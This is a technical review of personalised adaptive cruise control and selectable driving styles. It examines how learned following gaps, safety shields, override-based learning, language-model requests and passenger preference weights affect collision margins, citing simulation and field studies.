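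Suppose the agent is travelling at the same speed as the leader, with a gap of exactly one second (30 m), and both start braking at the same moment. If the leader brakes at 4 m/s², the agent stops 10 m behind it. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s², they collide after 4.4 seconds at a closing speed of 11.5 m/s (41 km/h). The agent would have needed a gap of 57 m, or 1.9 seconds, to stop in time.

The slow brakes matter much less in gentler traffic. An agent that reacted at once could keep the full one-second gap behind a leader braking at up to 3 m/s². When the gap falls below one second in ordinary driving, the more likely causes are the allowance in the constraint and simulated drives that start from a recorded gap already too short.

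A designer could also let the driver choose how much risk the constraint permits. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated car that joins a motorway. It calculates the cost limit from the user's attitude to risk and the density of traffic, then trains the agent with a Lagrange multiplier. A limit on expected cost cannot rule out individual dangerous actions, so a shield simulates each proposed manoeuvre and rejects it if it would lead to a collision. Because the cost limit depends on the user's preference, the shield is the only protection that is the same for everyone.

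### Checking the gap at every step

*Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (Hegde and Bouroche, 2025) also puts a shield around learning agents, but this one enforces a minimum time gap of 0.5 seconds at every step. The required distance grows with speed, so a car that is just far enough away can be too close a moment after it accelerates, and the shield adds a small buffer to allow for this. In simulated merging, the gap never fell below the minimum during evaluation and no cars crashed, while a comparable system without the shield often broke the limit. The simulation assumed that all vehicles shared their positions and speeds by radio without delay. The minimum was half as long as the one in *Adaptive Autopilot*, and at 30 m/s it would leave a car only 15 m behind its leader.

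*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in simulated traffic at up to 10 m/s. One agent learned with a Lagrange multiplier, while others had to check every action against a safe distance based on braking and reaction time. The table shows the share of test drives without a collision.

| Method | Two-lane road | Merging | Exiting |
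|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 8.6% | 97.3% | 62.1% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 96.9% | 57.1% | 40.0% |
| Highest-rated action that passes the check | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Yan and colleagues' own checked agent | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The checked agents were clearly safer, but the comparison probably makes an average limit look weaker than it is. When merging and exiting, the agent with the multiplier crashed more often than the one with no safety constraint, which suggests its training had gone wrong.

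Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, explain that an ordinary multiplier keeps rising for as long as the agent violates the constraint, and the training updates grow with it until learning becomes unstable. Roy and colleagues prevent this by making the weights add up to 1, and *Adaptive Autopilot* uses the same weights. Yang and colleagues drop the multiplier and constrain the worst moment of each trajectory instead of the average. They developed this method for following a planned path around obstacles, but it would also suit a minimum gap, because many long gaps could no longer offset one very short one.

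Checking every action did not prevent all collisions. When Yan and colleagues made neighbouring cars force their way into the lane, their agent crashed in 13.4% of drives on a three-lane road, compared with none in normal traffic.

The check also depends on an accurate model of the car. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, tested safety filters on 12 cruise controllers, 11 of them learned from data. Every tenth of a second, the filters checked that the gap was at least 3 m plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds. In three quarters of the 2,400 simulated runs, the car was heavier than normal, on a slope, or both, and in some of these its actuators were also weaker.

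Without a filter, the cars kept the required gap throughout only 1,001 runs and collided in 904. The number of successful runs rose to 1,785 with a barrier filter that assumed one standard car, 2,262 with one that adjusted its safety margin to recent prediction errors, and 2,375, or 99%, with one that allowed for eight combinations of weight, slope and actuator strength. None of the filtered cars collided, even when the gap became too short. All the filters received exact positions and speeds from the simulator, which a real car's sensors cannot provide.

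In a side experiment, Zhou and colleagues chose a safety margin to cover 90% of the errors in predicting the next tenth of a second. It covered 97% in an independent test, but in every one of 120 simulated drives of up to 50 seconds, at least one error exceeded it. Almost all of these errors occurred while the car ahead was changing speed, because the prediction method treated that car's speed as constant. A car braking at 4 m/s² is 0.4 m/s slower after a tenth of a second, and the margin allowed for an error of only 0.09 m/s.

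None of these experiments combined matching a driver's preferred gap with checking the gap at every step. For the aggressive agent in *Adaptive Autopilot*, a check on the one-second gap would remove the allowance and probably increase the imitation error a little. The check would have to account for how slowly the agent's braking builds up. If it also had to ensure that the car could stop behind a leader braking at 6 m/s², it would require the 1.9-second gap calculated above for 30 m/s, and the aggressive and normal agents would follow at the same distance on the motorway.

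## Learning the gap from demonstrations, overrides and spoken requests

Inverse reinforcement learning uses recorded driving to estimate the reward, or equivalently the cost, that would make this driving the best choice. A cruise control can then minimise the same cost in traffic that the recording doesn't contain.

A simple cost for following another car might be

cost = w_gap·(gap − preferred gap)² + w_speed·(closing speed)²

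Suppose a driver at 25 m/s (90 km/h) prefers a gap of 35 m, or 1.4 seconds, but is 45 m behind the lead vehicle. The driver closes up at a steady speed c for two seconds, after which the gap is still 10 − 2c metres too long. The total weighted penalty is lowest when c = 20/(4 + w_speed/w_gap). The weight on closing speed must therefore be six times the weight on the gap if the driver closes up at 2 m/s, and sixteen times if the driver closes up at 1 m/s. The best choice depends only on the ratio of the weights, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

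Real drivers aren't this consistent, so the usual method, maximum entropy, assumes only that the probability of a driver choosing a trajectory falls exponentially as its cost rises. The learning program starts with estimated weights, calculates how a car with those weights would drive, and compares the result with the recording. If the simulated car accelerates harder than the driver did, the program raises the weight on acceleration and tries again.

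This cost function penalises a gap that is 10 m too short as much as one that is 10 m too long. It does not account for braking distance, so a designer who wants a minimum gap has to add one.

### Copying two drivers

Ozkan and Ma (2021), in *Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control and Impacts on Mixed Traffic*, used this method to imitate how two people drive, using four recorded drives from each. Their cost function penalises acceleration and deviations from the driver's top speed, the leader's speed and the preferred gap.

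They then simulated the personalised car behind a leader that repeated the speeds of a real commute, with three simulated human drivers following. When the car copied the first driver, the time gap averaged 1.68 seconds over the four pairs of vehicles. When it copied the second, the average was 1.40 seconds, and the five vehicles together used about 2% more fuel. Two standard US test cycles gave the same 16% reduction in the time gap, with 2 to 6% more fuel.

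The three followers had identical settings in every run. If their gaps hardly changed, the whole difference came from the personalised car, and its gap was about 1.1 seconds shorter when it copied the second driver. The effect on surrounding traffic may therefore have been small.

Inverse reinforcement learning probably contributed little to that difference, because the weights it found were similar for both drivers (for the gap, 0.112 and 0.132). Ozkan and Ma calculated the preferred gap from the shortest time gap in the driver's recordings, plus 5 m, rather than inferring it. A driver who once followed closely in a hurry could therefore be given a gap almost that short as the everyday target.

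The controller enforces a minimum gap of 5 m as a hard constraint at every step of a three-second plan. The minimum is the same at all speeds, so at 30 m/s it equals a time gap of a sixth of a second. Because the preferred gap already includes 5 m, the minimum can't override a driver's preference in steady following. It could take effect when the leader brakes, but Ozkan and Ma assume the following car receives the leader's exact speed for the next few seconds by radio, and they set no limit on the following car's braking. They don't report whether the constraint ever changed a command.

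### A preferred gap for every speed

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Car Following for Autonomous Driving with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred the gap a driver prefers. They divided speeds up to 36 m/s and gaps up to 120 m into small steps and learned how strongly the driver favours each combination. They stored the gap the driver favoured most at each speed in a table, and a simple feedback controller brings the car to that gap. The tables also depend on the weather. One driver kept the shortest gaps in clear daylight and the longest in fog.

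Four people tried the system in a simulator, on 200-second trips. They spent 1.5 to 3.5% of the trip overriding it, compared with 12.0 to 33.5% for a cruise control based on the intelligent driver model. Overriding fell most, by 93.4%, for the fourth driver, who had no table of their own. The program had taken a short sample of this person's driving and picked the best match among the other drivers' tables.

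If someone else's table works that well, a few good presets might satisfy most people. The standard controller may also have been poor. Its nominal time gap was 1.5 seconds, but with its top speed set to 35 m/s, it would settle 69 m (2.3 seconds) behind a leader at 30 m/s. It also accelerated at no more than 0.73 m/s². The override results of the Gaussian-process system had the same weakness.

Zhao and colleagues do not specify a minimum gap for the 2022 system. They argue that separating the preference from the controller makes it possible to prove safety mathematically, but they give no such proof for the controller they used.

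### Updating the gap after an override

A table learned from manual driving goes out of date when the traffic or the driver's mood changes. The later system of Zhao and colleagues, from 2023, corrects it during the trip:

1. While the cruise control is off, the car records how the driver follows other vehicles. A remote computer learns the table from these recordings.
2. When the driver switches the cruise control on, the car downloads the table and follows it.
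3. If the driver presses a pedal, the car hands over control. A filter is meant to ignore presses that are too brief to mean much.
4. When the driver releases the pedal, the program estimates the gap they wanted. If the car is no faster than its leader, this is the current gap. If it is still faster, the program allows for the time it needs to slow down.
5. The program enters this gap in the table at the current speed, smooths the table across neighbouring speeds, and clamps every entry between a shortest and a longest time gap.
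6. After the trip, the remote computer retrains the model on the recorded overrides.

Five people tested four versions in a simulator, on two 300-second trips. One trip repeated traffic from their manual drives and the other had new traffic. The table gives the average share of the trip they spent overriding, and the pedal presses per minute over both trips.

| Controller | Familiar traffic | New traffic | Presses per minute |
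|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time gap | 23.5% | 17.1% | 10.7 |
| Fixed time gap, updated on override | 8.3% | 8.0% | 6.3 |
| Learned table | 14.6% | 14.4% | 6.4 |
| Learned table, updated on override | 6.1% | 9.0% | 4.1 |

Most of the benefit came from immediate updating. In new traffic, drivers spent slightly less time overriding when the updates started from a fixed gap than when they started from the learned table, although they pressed the pedals more often. One driver overrode the full system for 11.2% of the new trip, compared with 6.7% for the fixed gap. Another overrode the learned table more than the fixed gap on both trips, which adds to the evidence that some people don't want cruise control that drives as they do.

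The fixed gap was again a weak comparison. Drivers could choose 1, 3 or 4 seconds, so someone who prefers an ordinary gap of 1.5 or 2 seconds had no suitable setting. The more closely spaced settings of the BMW in Munich would have been a stronger comparison.

The minimum gap in this system is a lower limit on the table's entries, so it applies only to the gap the car aims for. Zhao and colleagues give no value for it and don't report whether any entry reached it. They also didn't test the retraining step separately.

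### Asking for a gap in words

A driver could also tell the car what they want. In *Contextual-Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control via Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Qin, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to turn a request into a speed command. Each synthetic training example combined a request with the weather or traffic, the speeds of both vehicles and the distance between them.

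The model first sorts the request into one or more of four objectives: safety, comfort, mobility and energy efficiency. Each combination has fixed settings. Safety sets the time to collision to 4 seconds, and mobility sets it to 2 seconds. Energy efficiency lowers the target speed from 33.3 to 20 m/s, and comfort limits how abruptly the acceleration may change. The model then calculates the next speed, keeping acceleration and braking within 3 m/s².

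None of these settings is a following gap, so they don't guarantee more distance when a driver asks for it. For example, given the safety request "It is snowing, keep a large following distance", the model would aim for a time to collision of 4 seconds. But a car closing at 1 m/s meets that target at a gap of only 4 m, and a car travelling at the same speed as the one ahead meets it at any gap.

The fine-tuned LLaMA model identified the objectives correctly in 16 of 20 test requests, and Mistral did so in 14. Some requests were ambiguous, because "efficient" can mean saving fuel or saving time. Both models date from 2023–24, and current ones would probably do better.

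The driving test was a single 15-second simulation in which the leader set off, covered 150 m and stopped, while the objective changed every five seconds. Both fine-tuned models avoided a collision, but three of the four versions without fine-tuning crashed, even though their instructions included the same settings. The safety statistics are based on little data. For example, Mistral's average time to collision of 54.9 seconds in the stage that put safety first comes from a single reading, because at the other four the car was no faster than its leader.

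The fixed settings and the acceleration limit restrict what the model should request, but the model applies them itself in its written answer. Qin and colleagues describe no separate program that checks the command, and there is no minimum gap for one to enforce.

*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025) takes a safer approach, in which the language model only adjusts the parameters of a conventional predictive controller, each within a permitted range. The ranges themselves also have to be safe. The margin to the edge of the track can be set from 0 to 1.0, so the model could remove it entirely while staying within its permitted range. In a cruise control, the lower end of the range for the time gap would have to be the minimum safe gap.

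### What a pedal press means

Researchers use overrides to train and evaluate these systems. Some evidence suggests that overrides reflect dissatisfaction. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), Schwager, Grimm and colleagues lent Porsches to employees for a week of commuting and asked them to explain every intervention aloud. The 17 drivers with usable data intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes. Those who intervened more often were less satisfied (a rank correlation of −0.60), and all 17 agreed that having to intervene less would make them happier.

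However, only 45 of those interventions, or 1.4%, were meant to adjust how the car followed the one ahead. In most of these, the driver wanted a shorter gap in stop-and-go traffic. The count leaves out changes to the time gap setting, and only 14% of the distance driven was on motorways, so it probably understates how much drivers care about the gap. Even so, a program that treated every accelerator press as a request for a shorter gap would usually be wrong.

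Accelerator presses are especially misleading when the driver wants to overtake. Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, recorded one driver overtaking on a French motorway. The driver mostly pressed the accelerator when stuck close behind a slower vehicle and travelling well below the target speed. These presses were meant to get past the vehicle, but a program that stored the gap at the end of each one could learn to follow more closely.

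Xu and colleagues trained their model only on manual driving and overrides, leaving out the times when the driver accepted the cruise control's behaviour. This choice could greatly change the following gap a program learns. Suppose a driver accepts a gap of 1.5 seconds 90% of the time and overrides the cruise control to follow at 1.0 second for the rest. A program that averages all the driving learns a gap of 1.45 seconds, while one that uses only the overrides learns 1.0. Their model predicts acceleration for overtaking and has no minimum gap. They plan to use its predictions to adjust an ordinary cruise control, whose existing safety limits would stay in place.

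Accidental presses also cause problems. In a 2026 simulator study, Schwager and colleagues tested a system that learns a driver's preferred speed at each point on a route. Average satisfaction among 43 people rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and the share of time with an intervention active fell from 55% to 23%. Everyone tried the ordinary system first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The system also learned from unintended presses, and drivers found it irritating to undo the result. Schwager and colleagues recommend classifying the reason for each intervention and learning only from those that a driver repeats over several trips.

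Even deliberate presses can make the gap too short. Suppose the car follows at 1.5 seconds, and each time the driver is in a hurry, they shorten the gap by 10% and the car adopts the new gap. After five such presses the gap is 0.89 seconds, and after ten it is 0.52. Smoothing the table slows this down but doesn't stop it. With a lower clamp of 1.0 second, the target would reach the clamp at the fourth press and stay there. Drivers could reverse the trend by braking, but only if they noticed that the gap had become too short.

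### Short gaps that feel comfortable

Drivers notice very short gaps. In *The Influence of Time Headway on Subjective Driver States* (Siebert, Oehl and Pfister, 2014), 33 students rode in a simulator at gaps of 0.5 to 4.0 seconds and speeds of 50, 100 and 150 km/h. At each speed, their ratings of risk and comfort changed little until the gap fell below a threshold, then worsened. An earlier experiment at 50 km/h had put this threshold between 1.5 and 2.0 seconds.

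Discomfort is still an unreliable guide to braking distance. With the unequal braking in the 56 m example, a car needs a gap of 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h but 2.2 seconds at 150 km/h. If drivers start to feel uncomfortable at the same time gap at every speed, as Siebert and colleagues expected, the discomfort comes early enough at 50 km/h but too late at 150 km/h. Drivers also differ widely. In the earlier experiment, people asked to follow as closely as they comfortably could left gaps averaging 1.78 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.89, so some were content with much less. The gap at which people become uncomfortable may also shrink as they get used to riding close to the car ahead.

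In normal traffic, a comfortable but unsafe gap produces no overrides. A driver may not press the brake until the leader brakes hard, and in the staged emergency that was too late for most drivers following at a 0.6-second gap. Judging controllers by override rate therefore favours one that follows too closely over one that stays too far back, because a long gap can annoy the driver on every trip. The override results for learned gaps don't include the smallest gap each controller allowed, so they can't rule out that a low override rate came from following too closely.

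### The case for fewer overrides

Supporters of personalisation can reply that if a slightly shorter gap leads people to keep cruise control on, they may be safer than they would be driving by hand.

The best support for this comes from a European field test with 100 customers' cars. *Behavioral Changes and User Acceptance of Adaptive Cruise Control* (Benmimoun, Zlocki and Eckstein) compares three months of driving without ACC with nine months when drivers could use it as they liked. On motorways with ACC active, the average time gap was 16% longer, gaps under 0.5 seconds were 73% less frequent and harsh braking was 67% less frequent. Collision warnings fell by about 80%, to 0.31 per 100 km. Some of this may be because drivers chose to use ACC in easier traffic, although the researchers tried to compare similar conditions.

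But these were ordinary cruise controls, and Benmimoun and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to settings that never go below the legal gap, which drivers sometimes ignore when driving by hand. A system that learned those drivers' shortest gaps would lose some of the benefit of keeping it on. Drivers also used the system more as the months went by, without any personalisation. Benmimoun and colleagues warn that dissatisfied drivers tend to switch such systems off, but they don't measure how often that happened.

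Their figures allow a rough estimate of whether more use of ACC would make up for shorter gaps. Drivers had ACC on for about half of their motorway distance, and without it they received at least 1.5 warnings per 100 km. If personalisation raised that share to 70%, which is only an assumption, the overall warning rate would fall by about a quarter, provided that ACC stayed as safe as before. If shorter gaps doubled the warning rate with ACC on, nearly all of that reduction would disappear. Zhao and colleagues tested their systems on trips of 200 and 300 seconds, far too short to show whether people would use them more.

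## Passenger preferences as weights, with a fixed weight on collision risk

A passenger in a fully automated car has no pedals, so the car has to learn their preferences another way. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) infers them from the passenger's mood during each trip. The controller learns how much weight the passenger puts on speed, comfort and avoiding motion sickness, but keeps the weight on collision risk fixed. In simulation, cars carrying passengers who preferred speed still came closer to colliding than those carrying passengers who preferred comfort.

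The simulated car drives on a straight three-lane motorway with 18 other vehicles and can change lanes, so the weights affect overtaking as well as following. The controller has no hard minimum gap. All the passengers are computer models.

### What the controller minimises

Every quarter of a second, the controller plans the next ten seconds and carries out the first step. It looks for the plan with the lowest total of

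½·(w_speed·S + w_sickness·M + w_comfort·A) + ½·R

The three learned weights add up to 1. The speed cost S is ((25 − v)/25)², where 25 m/s is the top speed, so each step costs 0.13 at 16 m/s and 0.04 at 20 m/s. The sickness cost M comes from a model of how motion sickness builds up in the passenger, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting). It rises steeply as the score approaches 1. The comfort cost A grows with the square of acceleration, braking and cornering forces. The collision risk R depends on the time to collision (TTC):

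R = (1 − TTC/5)² if TTC is under 5 seconds, and 0 otherwise

A time to collision of four seconds costs 0.04 and one of one second costs 0.64.

This penalty does little to keep a distance in steady following, because the time to collision is infinite at equal speeds. The controller treats vehicles as somewhat larger than they are, which adds about 2 m between two 5 m cars in line. Beyond those 2 m, the car can close a fifth of the remaining gap every second without incurring the penalty, because the time to collision never drops below five seconds. If it's stuck 32 m behind a slower leader, it can close to 13 m in five seconds and 6 m in ten, and doing so lowers its speed cost. Mo and colleagues don't report following distances, so it's unclear from their results whether this happened.

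A separate supervisor checks the first 1.5 seconds of each plan. If it predicts a collision or a departure from the road, it tries a list of constant commands and picks the safe one that changes speed and heading least. If none is safe, it picks the one that delays the predicted violation longest.

The protection that 1.5 seconds gives depends on the closing speed. The car can brake at 4 m/s², so when it closes at 12 m/s on a vehicle travelling at a constant speed, it needs a gap of 18 m to avoid a collision, exactly the distance it closes in 1.5 seconds. The 1.5 seconds is therefore enough for nearly every encounter in the simulation, where the other vehicles aimed for 12 to 21 m/s. But a car approaching a stationary queue at 25 m/s needs 78 m to stop, and would be only about 38 m away when the time to collision fell to the supervisor's 1.5 seconds.

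### Learning weights from pairs of trips

After each one-minute trip, the learning program adds up the three passenger costs and averages the passenger's emotion score. It then compares trips in pairs and assumes that the passenger preferred the one with the higher score. For any set of weights, the probability that the passenger prefers trip A to trip B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(weighted cost of B − weighted cost of A)))

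Suppose trip A has a speed cost 3 points lower than trip B's, a comfort cost 3 points higher and the same sickness cost. Weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.1 on comfort give an 82% probability that the passenger prefers A. Swapping the two weights gives 18%. If the passenger prefers A, the odds of the speed-oriented weights over the comfort-oriented ones increase by a factor of 4.5.

The program starts from equal weights and updates them after every eight trips. Each update uses up to eight pairs whose outcomes are hard to predict from the current estimate. The program then averages over the plausible weights and uses the result for the next trips. Each simulated passenger took 256 learning trips, so the program updated the weights 32 times.

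Mo and colleagues created three passengers. Alice's emotion score is the car's speed. Bob's also rises with speed but falls with acceleration, braking, cornering and sickness. Zoey likes speed until her sickness reaches 1, when her score collapses. Each passenger could have low, medium or high susceptibility to motion sickness, which made nine cases.

None of the three formulas includes the distance to other vehicles, so short gaps never frighten these simulated passengers. Siebert and colleagues found in their simulator that real people dislike very short gaps, and even a real speed lover might give a close approach a bad score. Because the weight on risk is fixed, the program could only attribute that score to speed, comfort or sickness.

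### Why the margin changes when the weight doesn't

With a fixed weight on collision risk, a given risk always carries the same penalty. The car will still take more risk if the passenger's weights place a higher value on the benefit.

Suppose a car can stay at 16 m/s behind slower traffic for the ten seconds of its plan, or overtake and average 20 m/s. Overtaking reduces the speed cost by 3.6 points, which the controller multiplies by the speed weight. It also puts the car at a time to collision of two seconds for one second, which adds 1.44 points of risk. Leaving out comfort and sickness, and cancelling the factor of one half that applies to both terms, overtaking is worthwhile if the speed weight is above 0.40. The car therefore stays behind with the starting weight of one third, but overtakes with the weight of 0.97 that the program learned for Alice at high susceptibility.

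With the starting weights, the same saving of time would offset the penalty for one second spent at a time to collision of 2.3 seconds. With Bob's weights at medium susceptibility, that time to collision would be 2.9 seconds, and with Alice's it would be 0.3 seconds. The supervisor should step in before the time to collision falls to 0.3 seconds, so for a passenger like Alice the 1.5-second check provides much of the protection that the risk penalty provides for Bob.

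To hold the margin constant, a designer would need a hard constraint like the barrier controller's. The program instead used smooth weights to try to keep Zoey's sickness below her threshold of 1, which is the same kind of limit as a minimum gap. At high susceptibility, three of her four final test trips stayed below the threshold, but the other exceeded it for 7.75 seconds. Her average emotion score fell from 0.7 to −33.

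### How close each passenger's car came

Mo and colleagues tested the final weights on four new trips per case. They recorded the shortest time to collision on each trip and how often the supervisor replaced the planned command.

| Passenger | Susceptibility | Speed weight | Mean minimum time to collision | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Low | 0.87 | 2.73 s | 2.29% |
| Alice | Medium | 0.98 | 3.46 s | 1.35% |
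| Alice | High | 0.97 | 1.55 s | 4.27% |
| Bob | Low | 0.14 | 4.50 s | 1.25% |
| Bob | Medium | 0.20 | 4.09 s | 1.15% |
| Bob | High | 0.55 | 3.81 s | 0.63% |
| Zoey | Low | 0.87 | 3.08 s | 1.98% |
| Zoey | Medium | 0.82 | 2.96 s | 1.88% |
| Zoey | High | 0.61 | 3.35 s | 1.77% |

At high susceptibility, Alice's minimum time to collision averaged 1.55 seconds and Bob's 3.81. The supervisor intervened on 41 of Alice's 960 control steps and six of Bob's. All three of Bob's cases had a longer minimum time to collision than any of Alice's or Zoey's. Across the nine cases, a higher speed weight generally went with a shorter minimum (rank correlation −0.70).

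The 1.55 seconds probably has little to do with motion sickness. Alice's emotion score doesn't include sickness, and her learned weights were almost identical at medium and high susceptibility, yet her minimum time to collision was 3.46 seconds in one case and 1.55 in the other. With only four trips per case, a small change in when the car meets other traffic could account for much of that difference.

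Mo and colleagues drove the same four test trips with the starting weights, but they report the minimum time to collision and the interventions only for the final weights, so we can't tell how much learning reduced Alice's margin or whether it increased Bob's.

At low susceptibility, Alice's and Bob's cars began with the same weights and averaged almost the same speed, 17.3 and 17.2 m/s, so their safety margins were probably similar too. After learning, Alice's car averaged 18.8 m/s with a minimum time to collision of 2.73 seconds, while Bob's still averaged 17.2 m/s with a minimum of 4.50 seconds. Learning is the most likely reason for that difference, though four trips each are too few to establish its size.

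### No collisions, but some impossible manoeuvres

The full method had no collisions in 2,304 learning trips and 1,188 evaluation trips, which total about 58 hours of driving. Even if every trip had been independent, this result would be compatible with a true rate of up to one collision in 19 hours. The evaluation trips aren't independent, because they repeat the same four starting situations per case, once for each set of weights. The other vehicles follow the intelligent driver model and the tests include no staged emergency stop, so the trips provide little evidence about how the method handles a leader that brakes hard.

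On 49 control steps, the supervisor found no safe command in its list and could only delay the predicted violation. On 106 steps, the car exceeded its own motion limits. Ninety of these came from a fallback that takes over when the planner fails to find a solution, and 16 from the supervisor's interventions. The highest cornering acceleration was 11.7 m/s², more than five times the limit and beyond the grip of most road tyres. Mo and colleagues say the fallback and the supervisor must both keep the car within its motion limits before anyone installs the controller in a car.

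They also repeated the experiment without the comfort cost. Acceleration became harsher, and the car had one collision in 2,304 learning trips. A single collision could be chance, but a passenger's wish for comfort may also provide some safety. If so, a controller would lose that safety when it learns that the passenger cares only about speed.

### Selectable styles in end-to-end driving systems

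Similar trade-offs appear in end-to-end driving systems, where one neural network turns camera images or other sensor data into a planned path or driving commands. Several recent systems let the user choose an aggressive or a cautious style.

Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *StyleDrive*, labelled nearly 30,000 real driving scenes as aggressive, normal or conservative, and trained existing driving networks to follow the label. They then tested one network on the same scenes with the style fixed at each setting. The aggressive setting lost 2.6 points out of 100 for collisions, and the conservative setting lost 1.8. For short times to collision, the aggressive setting lost 8.0 points and the conservative setting 5.0. The benchmark's minimum time to collision is 0.8 seconds for aggressive driving and 1.2 seconds for conservative driving. If those minimums applied in this test, the real difference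 in short times to collision was larger than the scores show.

The other vehicles in this benchmark replay their recorded movements, so they can't brake to avoid the car or react when it cuts them off. The style labels are also doubtful. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the car was nearly stationary in 77.5% of the scenes labelled conservative, so part of what the network learned as caution may just be moving slowly.

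*PADriver* (Kou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest loss of safety, in a language model trained to drive on a simulated motorway using an overhead view of the road. Before each action, the model rates the danger of every option from 0 to 9, and the chosen mode affects how much danger it accepts. The average rating of the chosen action was 1.4 in slow mode and 3.2 in fast mode. The car completed 29 of 30 half-minute runs in slow mode, 25 in normal mode and 17 in fast mode. It kept at least 5 m from the vehicle ahead 90% of the time in slow mode and 67% in fast mode, when it averaged 87 km/h. At that speed, 5 m is a time gap of 0.2 seconds.

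A passenger can also choose the style in ordinary language. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, trained a system to respond to instructions such as "I'm late for work". For each style, a language model proposed the training weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, and experts reviewed them. The style also set the minimum time to collision at which the car kept its safety reward, which was shorter for aggressive driving. In simulated town and motorway traffic, the car completed 71.6% of routes successfully in the conservative style and 67.4% in the aggressive style. The average following distance fell from 30.1 m in the conservative style to 26.4 m in the aggressive style. Because the car also drove faster, the time gap fell proportionally more, from roughly 4.9 to 3.4 seconds.

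When Wang and colleagues fixed all three weights and varied only the thresholds for time to collision and comfort, the difference between the two styles almost disappeared. Both completed 71% of routes, and their following distances differed by less than half a metre. This is consistent with the results for Alice and Bob, because *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* fixes only the weight on risk and lets the speed weight rise from a third to nearly 1.

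In *Crisp-Drive*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied both the collision penalty and the rewards for making progress with the driving style. They tested the styles on a real, low-speed automated vehicle that had to turn, avoid obstacles, and deal with pedestrians and oncoming vehicles. The aggressive style had five collisions in 60 trials, and the conservative and moderate styles had one each. In simulation, the aggressive style scored much higher than the conservative style at overtaking (75 points against 45) but lower at emergency braking (70 against 80) and giving way (45 against 65).

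| System | Safety measure | Cautious setting | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Points lost for collisions | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Kou and colleagues | Runs not completed | 1 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Wang and colleagues, *Drive My Way* | Routes not completed successfully | 28.4% | 32.6% |
| Han and colleagues | Collisions on a real vehicle | 1 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

The aggressive setting did worse in all four systems, but only the difference in *PADriver* is far too large to be chance. One collision against five in 60 trials would happen by chance about one time in five. The route results in *Drive My Way* differ by about nine of the benchmark's 220 routes, and a route can fail for reasons other than a collision.

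Zheng and colleagues report a partial exception. They trained one network to imitate six other driving systems, each with its own style, and let the user adjust the strength of each style. Compared with the network's default driving, the most assertive style raised the no-collision score from 98.8 to 99.5 and the time-to-collision score from 96.3 to 98.1. A selector probably contributed to these gains. It ranks the 16 possible paths the network generates for each scene, using the map and a forecast of where nearby vehicles will go.

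With the assertive style, the typical minimum time gap fell from 3.76 to 3.03 seconds, and the minimum time to collision fell from 4.37 to 3.30 seconds. The scores still improved because they count how often the car fails a test, and a car with three seconds left instead of four still passes.

"Assertive" in this experiment means harsh acceleration, braking and steering, which don't necessarily involve following closely. The smoothest of the six styles had a minimum time gap of 2.86 seconds, even shorter than the most assertive style's, and the lowest no-collision score, 97.5.

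## Production cars: learned style at Hyundai and Kia, chosen profiles at Tesla

Hyundai and its sister brand Kia already sell cars whose cruise control learns from the driver, while Tesla lets drivers choose among named styles, from Sloth to Mad Max. Hyundai says its system avoids learning unsafe driving, and Tesla holds the driver responsible for what the car does in the chosen style. The Hyundai and Kia manual pages and Tesla's profile descriptions do not give the gap that a personalised car will keep. Hyundai gives distances in metres only for its ordinary gap button.

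### Four settings on a button

The button cycles through four settings. Hyundai's *Smart Cruise Control Operation*, a page of the owner's manual, gives the distance for each at 90 km/h (25 m/s). The table converts these distances to time gaps. It also uses the braking formula to show how hard the leader can brake without causing a collision, if both cars are travelling at 90 km/h and the follower responds after one second. The follower's braking rates of 3 and 5 m/s² are examples and don't come from Hyundai.

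| Setting | Distance | Time gap | Leader's braking limit if follower brakes at 3 m/s² | Leader's braking limit if follower brakes at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 1 | 25 m | 1.0 s | 3.0 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| Distance 2 | 30 m | 1.2 s | 3.2 m/s² | 5.4 m/s² |
| Distance 3 | 40 m | 1.6 s | 3.5 m/s² | 6.6 m/s² |
| Distance 4 | 52.5 m | 2.1 s | 4.1 m/s² | 8.9 m/s² |

The range is almost the same as that of the BMW in Munich. For Distance 2, the manual also gives 106 feet (32 m), which would make the time gap 1.3 seconds. Hyundai says that changing the setting may hardly change the distance at low speeds.

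A driver who prefers any gap between 1.0 and 2.1 seconds can choose one of these settings that is within a quarter of a second of it. Learning can therefore improve the steady gap only slightly for these drivers, although it may still help with acceleration or with a preference that varies with speed. It could change the gap much more for drivers who like to follow at less than a second, and the limit on what the car may learn matters most for them.

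### A style learned from manual driving

In 2019, Hyundai Motor Group presented what it called the first cruise control to use machine learning. The front camera and radar send data to a central computer, which works out the driver's usual distance from the vehicle ahead, how quickly they accelerate and how promptly they respond to traffic. It takes speed and driving conditions into account and distinguishes more than 10,000 patterns. That number measures how finely the system can divide up driving styles, but not how accurately it reproduces a particular driver's style.

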